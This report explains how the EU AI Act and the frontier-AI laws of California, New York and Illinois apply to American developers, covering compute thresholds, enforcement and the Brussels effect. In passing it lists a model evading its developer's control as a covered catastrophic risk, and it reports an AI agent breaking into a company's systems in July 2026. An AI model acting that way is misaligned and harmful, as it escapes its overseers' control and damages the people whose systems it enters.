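# EU general-purpose AI rules and US state laws as binding duties on American frontier developers

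## The laws and the regulators

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, able to write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Four laws place specific duties on the American companies that build these models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on them since August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law.

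### Frontier models and the companies that train them

Statutes need a more precise threshold than "leading edge", so European and American legislators based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The operations counted are the multiplications and additions in every pass.

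Training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, since a well-trained small model can outperform a poorly trained large one. It is useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before the run begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that shapes how a model behaves) as well as the original run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never sells the model.

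Few companies can pay for runs of that size, and most of them are American. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of the developers the four laws govern, and all four companies have their headquarters in the United States. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the press release from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announcing the state's law, reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, but does not explain how the 50 were chosen. It also gives a more useful figure for showing that developers are based where the money for very large training runs is concentrated, which is that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning startups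 in 2024.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, which it bans, restricts or leaves alone according to their danger. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. American companies fall under that chapter because they offer their models in the EU. Article 2, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is the developer that puts a model out under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, which a San Francisco company does by selling access to customers in Paris.

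The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* divides the duties into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission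 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 55 is short and may leave a developer unsure what an adequate evaluation looks like, which the Code of Practice is meant to clarify. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers in the upper tier. Signing is optional. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance to the Commission another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

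The AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. It has no separate legal existence, and the Act treats references to it as references to the Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

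In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that it gives businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not delay the chapter on general-purpose models, which still applies from August 2025 under the amended text of the Act's *Article 113*.

### The three state laws

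The three state laws use "the same core regulatory template", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's control. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

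California came first with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It mainly requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state leaves much of the framework's content to the developer. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that handles disasters, of critical safety incidents. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

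New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began as a tougher bill. According to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban on deployment, and the resulting law looks much like SB 53.

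New York gives supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise oversees banks and insurers. That department can write further rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. In both states, the Attorney General brings the lawsuits.

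Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR reads the law as requiring auditors to check whether a company followed the procedures the law requires, not to certify that a model is safe. Large frontier developers must have a disclosure statement on file from January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't begin until January 2028. Incident reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the Attorney General may sue for the main penalties.

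Federal law could preempt, or displace, all three state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. The White House has put pressure on state AI laws by executive order, but Congress has not enacted a statute that would displace these three.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
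| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; most of its provisions do not yet apply | EU AI Act |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | Office of Governor Gavin Newsom |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Future of Privacy Forum |
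| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | METR |
| 27 March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the amendments to the RAISE Act | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor J.B. Pritzker signs SB 315 | Morrison Foerster |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models | European Commission |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect | METR |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | METR |

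### Three senses of "binding"

People who argue about whether these laws bind American developers often mean different things by "bind." A rule binds *in law* when a statute places a duty on the company and that duty applies now. It is *enforceable* when an authority has the power to respond to a breach with a penalty or an order. It binds *in practice* when the company does something it would not have done without the rule. A duty that exists in law and can be enforced is binding in the ordinary legal sense, whether or not it changes anyone's conduct. A company may also change its conduct because of a rule that nobody can enforce.

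From August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk were legally bound by the duties in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but for the first year the Commission could do little if they ignored them. Under Article 113, the chapter on general-purpose models applied a year early, except for Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine providers. The section on supervising and investigating providers also did not apply until the Act's general start date of August 2026.

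In the year before the European Commission could impose fines, its AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risk, according to the Commission's help site for the Act. The Commission says these talks are its first choice of tool even now that it can impose fines. The talks might be a sign that the duties had some influence before penalties backed them, though this is the regulator's own account and does not identify anything a company did differently. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a news report from the week the powers took effect, left open whether the rules would remain largely "obligations on paper".

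In California, the duty and the power to enforce it both took effect on 1 January 2026, and in New York both will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's statute will be in effect throughout 2027, but large frontier developers will not have to provide the state with a framework or an audit that year.

Companies can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta has, so it is not legally binding. But the Commission told prospective signatories that its enforcement would focus on whether they follow the Code (European Commission, 2025). For companies that sign, the Code therefore becomes the main standard for judging whether they meet a binding duty.

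Binding in practice is the hardest of the three to establish. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature stated that the major developers had already been publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and New York's legislature adopted nearly the same words. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the company published it because of SB 53. Better evidence would be a practice that began only when a duty took effect, or one that the company had resisted until then.

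According to the same finding, not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The law made a difference here, though it is not obvious from the developers' websites. Before 2026, a developer in California could rewrite its framework or quietly drop it and face only criticism. A large frontier developer must now keep a framework and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. If it breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can take it to court.

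## Four answers to who regulates American developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors have duties under both European and American law, and commentators disagree about which authority these companies have most reason to follow. Some say the European Commission, and others say the three states. A third answer is that the rules developed together and no one place leads. A fourth is that nobody regulates these companies yet, because the laws mostly hold them to rules they chose themselves.

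### Brussels

In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) called the Commission "the world's most prominent regulator" of AI on the day it gained its enforcement powers.

1. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the AI Act, and the EU is too valuable a market for a leading developer to abandon.
2. The Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do.
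3. The Commission can impose far larger fines than the states can, and it can have a model removed from the European market.
4. Once a developer has made a model comply for Europe, selling the same model everywhere is usually cheaper than maintaining two.

If all four hold, the Commission shapes what American developers do at home as well as in Europe. The first three are enough to conclude that it regulates the models they sell to Europeans.

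Nagrath (2026), an opponent of the Act, provides some of the best support for the first premise. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* argues that compliance will hold American companies back against Chinese rivals, which could only be true if the Act binds them. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers, seven of them American and one European, have probably trained a model large enough for the Act's stricter tier. American chatbots also receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, so leaving Europe would mean giving up a market these companies already dominate.

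On the second premise, the fullest comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In it, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compare six state bills, some now law, with the EU's Code of Practice and two sets of voluntary commitments. The EU's stricter tier begins at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and the AI Office can designate smaller models. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Caroli and Mehta counted three models above the states' threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The EU also lists more risks, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out.

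As for fines, Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for a provider of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which owns Google, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion. (Nagrath gives a figure of 7 percent, but that is the Act's ceiling for other kinds of breach.)

### The Brussels effect

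The fourth premise comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how the EU sets rules for much of the world without needing other countries to cooperate. In the effect's *de facto* form, multinational companies apply EU rules across their whole business because that suits them better than following several sets of rules. In its *de jure* form, other governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

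The two forms can be linked. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) argues that companies that have already adjusted to EU rules often lobby their own governments to adopt them, so that domestic competitors who don't export to Europe bear the same costs. Most of these companies would prefer laxer rules, but they comply because losing European customers would cost them more.

Bradford doesn't expect this to happen with every EU law. An interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), sets out five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a consumer market that companies can't avoid, a regulator with enough expertise and resources, and the political will to write strict rules. The rules must also govern something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital, which investors can take out of Europe. The last condition, which Bradford says matters most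 to the analysis, is "non-divisibility", meaning that companies find it impractical to behave one way in Europe and another way elsewhere. The reason may be legal (two companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others), technical (a data system may be hard to split by region) or economic (making two versions may sacrifice economies of scale).

Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer usually trains one set of weights for the whole world, so a test it runs to satisfy the Commission also tests the model it sells in Texas. Developers can vary release dates, features and filters by country much more easily. Bertuzzi expects some of the most advanced models to arrive in the EU a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is optimistic about the Act's reach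 but notes that some American firms redesigned only their European services in response to earlier EU digital laws. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a worldwide effect on how developers test models than on what they offer American customers.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the AI Act while it was still a draft. In their account, a company decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to "differentiate" by selling a compliant product in Europe and a non-compliant one elsewhere. Differentiating costs most when compliance requires "early forking", which means changing a basic feature at the start of development and then maintaining two lines of technology. It costs little when the company only has to add a disclaimer at the top of a chat window.

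Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the Act, above all for high-risk systems such as medical devices and software that manages workers. That prediction remains untested because the EU has postponed the rules for major categories of high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, but they thought the Act might still have an effect on such models if developers could not comply without changing them fundamentally. They also considered it plausible that American states would borrow from the EU, as California had with data protection, and much less likely that Congress would.

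Early evidence of a wider effect is thin. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal AI governance framework, 53 percent of those cited the Act in their disclosures, and 47 percent of the companies citing it have headquarters outside the EU. That amounts to fewer than 100 non-EU companies, about 34 of them American, and few of the businesses studied train frontier models. Hajdari also treats the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company in Ohio that sells an AI system in Europe may well have one. That obligation would explain its compliance without a Brussels effect.

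### The states

The argument for the states starts from where the companies are.

1. The leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, where state authorities can pursue their staff and records through American courts.
2. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same scope, definitions and core duties, which together work as a single regime.
3. Developers will probably follow the strictest version of that regime for all their customers.

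The three states would then have created a national standard without Congress. Dunne (2026) makes most of this case in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a George Washington University paper, and believes that the states deliberately coordinated, each adding a different part. Dunne is more cautious about the result, phrasing the heading "A De Facto National Standard?" as a question and writing only that the three "may well shape US policy".

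*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, supports the second premise. It credits California's law with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report calls the approach "trust but verify": companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. It predicts that California's early decisions, such as how detailed a company's framework must be, will affect how the state manages AI risks for years.

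Being close to the companies helps the states most when a case depends on documents or witnesses. California can sue a San Francisco company without foreign cooperation. The Commission can partly make up for its distance by fining companies that refuse to hand over information.

Dunne supports the third premise by analogy with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which many companies chose to follow worldwide. This argument applies Bradford's mechanism inside the United States. Bradford developed the mechanism from an American example, the "California effect" that scholars had already described, in which manufacturers who wanted to sell in California built all their products to its strict environmental standards. But the mechanism favours the strictest regulator, which is a problem for the states. Where the EU requires more than California, a company that wants one standard to use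 everywhere would choose the EU's.

So the states can lead only where they require something the EU doesn't. The best candidate is Illinois's independent audit. The AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation of models. The Code of Practice does, according to CSIS, but it excuses a signatory whose model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or who can't find a suitable expert. But Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

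Dunne also points to Congress, where Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that borrows heavily from the state laws. The draft would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. If something like it passed, the state laws would shape the national standard, but the states could lose the power to enforce their own.

### No one place

Caroli and Mehta argue that the jurisdictions' rules developed through "coevolution", rather than through any one jurisdiction exporting its rules to the others.

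1. The European and American texts share a core. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them.
2. The first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI was American: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.
3. Between late 2023 and 2025, many of the same experts, companies and civil society groups worked on the European and the American texts.
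4. This shared history explains the likeness between the laws better than copying from Brussels does.

The compute threshold is their clearest evidence. Biden's order used 10^26 operations, and most state bills have kept that number. EU negotiators were working on their own chapter at about the same time and treated the order as a benchmark, but settled on a lower figure.

Some of the same people worked on AI policy in both the EU and California. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was a vocal supporter of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and shortly afterwards began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the California policy report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their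 views on both sides of the Atlantic. One author of the Carnegie report now works at Anthropic, and another works at the office that receives California's incident reports.

SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that California was imitating Europe. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

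This shows that the drafters were in contact, but not which side borrowed from the other. Bommasani could just as easily have carried ideas from Brussels to Sacramento as from Sacramento to Brussels. Caroli and Mehta themselves accept that EU policy may have had some influence.

Their argument does count against a de jure Brussels effect, at least in the form Bradford describes, where companies adapt to EU rules first and then lobby for them at home. Newsom signed SB 53 less than two months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. That left companies little time to adapt and then lobby, even if they had started preparing early.

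Coevolution does not rule out a de facto Brussels effect. Bradford is explicit that companies can spread EU rules while other governments keep their own. If OpenAI tested every model for large-scale manipulation because the EU requires it, and then sold the tested model in the United States, that would be a Brussels effect, regardless of who first proposed the 10^26 compute threshold. Coevolution makes such an effect harder to detect, because a company that publishes a safety framework may be responding to EU laws, American laws or neither. Duties that only the EU imposes, such as assessing threats to fundamental rights, adopting a copyright policy and summarising training content, provide better evidence. If a developer also applies these outside Europe, EU law is the more likely cause.

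### Nobody yet

The sceptical answer concedes that the laws are in force, or soon will be, and denies that they constrain anyone very much.

1. The state laws require a developer to write a framework and follow it, but leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. The AI Act's own duties are broadly worded, and the Code that fills in the detail is voluntary.
3. None of the four laws flatly forbids a developer to release a model that it considers too dangerous.

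A company can therefore comply with the laws without taking any precaution it would not have taken anyway. Caroli and Mehta come close to this position despite their interest in what the laws have in common. They observe that state bills have lost their most controversial provisions before enactment, and that the recent ones converge on "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations". Their example is Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its ability to find security flaws in software. "No authority could have compelled that decision," they write, and a different company might have released the model. They want the law to require such restraint.

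Other critics who want stronger rules complain about particular gaps. In the debate over outside evaluation, Bengio has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticized the "silence" in Europe after an AI agent broke into a company's systems in July 2026.

Prominent opponents of regulation mostly argue the reverse, that the rules demand too much. Nagrath makes this argument, as did Joel Kaplan of Meta when the company refused to sign the Code. Gross (2025), in *EU’s new AI code of practice could set regulatory standard*, quotes Kaplan's complaint that the Code contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Opponents come closest to the sceptical answer on California's law. CSIS reports, without giving names, that some former critics of state bills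 now regard a framework like SB 53 as sensible and rather light-touch. Their acceptance fits the suspicion that the law places little burden on developers.

The sceptics are right that the duties are loose, but a loose duty can still be binding, since California can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The Mythos example is also out of date, because a developer's goodwill is no longer the only safeguard. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the Commission can now have a model withdrawn in the EU. Neither power is a general rule against releasing dangerous models, which is what Caroli and Mehta want.

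### Where the answers part

Most of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact.

1. How many developers and models does each law cover? If every leading American company falls under all four laws anyway, the EU's lower threshold adds less than the Brussels argument suggests.
2. How much do the duties leave to the developer? The sceptical answer depends on regulators having no standard of their own against which to judge a company's framework.
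3. Do the laws reach models that a company is still testing, or uses only internally? If the greatest risks arise before release, the states may have the better position, since their definition of a frontier developer applies from the start of training.
4. Can the authorities enforce what they have enacted? Christoph describes the AI Office as badly under-resourced, and cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.
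5. What have regulators done when something went wrong? By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Questions are more than silence, though less than a penalty.
6. Do developers use one set of practices everywhere, and if so, whose? Both the Brussels effect and the claim of a national standard set by the states rely on this. In August 2025 the lawyer Vivien Peaden told Gross that if most of the leading developers followed the Code, "the others will follow". A year later Meta still hadn't signed.
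7. What will Washington do? The states lose their claim if Congress displaces their laws, and the Commission's is weaker if American pressure deters it from using its powers.

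## Which companies and models are covered

All four laws rely on a count of training operations. The EU's AI Act uses it to classify models, so a company can have one model in the stricter tier and another outside it. The state laws use it first to classify companies. A company has some duties as soon as it starts a large enough training run and takes on others each time it releases a model of that size.

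### The European tests

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rule of thumb. They treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only a guide, so a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because it performs a single task.

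Article 51 puts a model in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier. The count is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and under the guidelines it also includes the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data.

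A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training has finished. The developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter tier.

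The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A model trained more efficiently may therefore still fall in the stricter tier. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months.

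Under the guidelines, a company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A bank that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents will use far less compute than that.

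A developer that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The EU AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute. It had not done so by 28 July 2026, when METR last updated its comparison of the four laws.

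### The state tests

All three states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large frontier developer at $500 million in yearly revenue. The revenue test covers gross revenue from the previous calendar year and includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid it by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that earns little. A company that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027.

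The revenue test was a late addition to California's bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act has two limits that California's SB 53 lacks (Justine Gluck, Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. The territorial limit makes little difference to a company like OpenAI, which has customers in New York.

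Some state duties apply to the company regardless of how many models it releases in a year. A large frontier developer must have a safety framework, and in New York and Illinois it must also have a disclosure statement on file. Other duties apply to particular models. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. The duty to report safety incidents also covers only frontier models. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, according to Gluck, but doesn't require it.

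A company over the compute threshold but under the revenue threshold has far less to do. It must publish what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls a "high-level transparency report" and report incidents. The reporting duty is legally binding on such a company but hardly enforceable, because the Attorney General can use SB 53's civil penalties only against large frontier developers.

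Changing the definitions takes longer in California than in Brussels because the legislature has to vote on the Department of Technology's recommendations. The department took public comments until June 2026. Its first set of recommendations is due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of the reports that agencies owe the legislature.

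### Worked examples

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of data behind it can estimate its training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

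| Model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 700 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The 700-billion model after reinforcement learning that used 2 × 10^25 operations | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
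| 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The first row gives the figures Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The EU presumes that this model has systemic risk, though Meta has until August 2027 to comply because it is an older model. Llama 3.1 would not by itself make Meta a frontier developer in California.

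The 700-billion model starts out below the states' threshold, but reinforcement learning takes it over because the states count later training. A developer that checked only the original run would wrongly conclude that the model was under the threshold.

The model in the last row is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only the active parameters go into the formula, so the model needs a tenth of the compute of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, and it barely crosses the EU threshold. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about a "trillion-parameter model" whether any of these laws covers it.

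Suppose a startup with $40 million in yearly revenue trains the ordinary trillion-parameter model. If it sells the model in Europe, it has the full set of systemic-risk duties. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must provide a short report when it releases the model but does not have to publish a safety framework. It would count as a large developer if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled it, because the revenue of affiliates counts. Even a company with $50 billion in revenue is not a frontier developer there if it has never started a training run above 10^26.

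### Claude models under the state threshold

According to CSIS, Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

That conclusion is too narrow. A company becomes a frontier developer by starting a large enough training run, even for a model the public has never heard of. Epoch can only count models it has enough information to make an estimate for. CSIS also treats the revenue test as a condition for any coverage, but the test only determines which developers have the heavier duties. METR's list of companies the laws govern also includes Google and Anthropic.

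All three models came out before August 2025, so the developer of any that was on the EU market by then has until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. They also came out before SB 53 took effect, so none of the models in Epoch's top group would have required a California transparency report unless xAI or OpenAI substantially modified one later.

Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 make the gap between the European and American thresholds look more important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan was mainly discussing a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI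 companies pace their development using "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins.

The figure appears to be counted in much the same way as under the state laws. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN also quotes Anthropic as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less" than 10^26.

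SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases a Claude model under the threshold, or to notify California if that model causes a critical safety incident. Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall outside the parts of the state laws that apply to individual models. But if Anthropic voluntarily promises in its safety framework to run certain tests on every Claude model, the state may have grounds to enforce that promise.

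None of this exempts Anthropic itself from the laws, because Kaplan wrote "most", and a single run above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more. Nesov is an outsider, and his suggestion that they did is a guess.

Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so the statement does not establish how many Claude models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model could use considerably less than 10^26 and still be several times over that threshold. If a model fell below 10^25, the Commission could still designate it, and one that had advanced the frontier would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities almost exactly.

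The disclosure also makes counts like Epoch's less certain, because it shows that outsiders have overestimated the compute of at least one leading developer. Some Claude models that people had placed near or above the state threshold are probably below it. The disclosure is not direct evidence about Grok or GPT-4.5, which Anthropic does not make.

The EU's lower threshold covers many models that the state laws leave out. It makes less difference to which companies are covered, because the best-known American developers appear to fall under both systems.

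### Compute and company size as tests

A model's compute is a single number known before training starts, and a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. The Department of Technology must weigh similar qualities when it reviews SB 53's definitions. According to Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

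Compute does well on the first two and badly on the third. The public learned that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations because Anthropic chose to publish this. The AI Act requires developers to record a model's training compute in documents that the AI Office can request, so regulators can get the number even when the public can't. California has no registration step, so a developer that believes it is below the threshold doesn't have to show the state its calculation.

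A more serious objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores from Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities. GPT-4.5, one of the three models above 10^26 in Epoch's count, scored 137, while OpenAI's o3, which is not among the three, scored 149. Anthropic did not test every model under the same conditions, so the exact gap may be off, but the ranking is the reverse of what it would be if more compute always meant more capability. OpenAI trained o3 to reason through problems step by step, and much of its advantage came from reinforcement learning.

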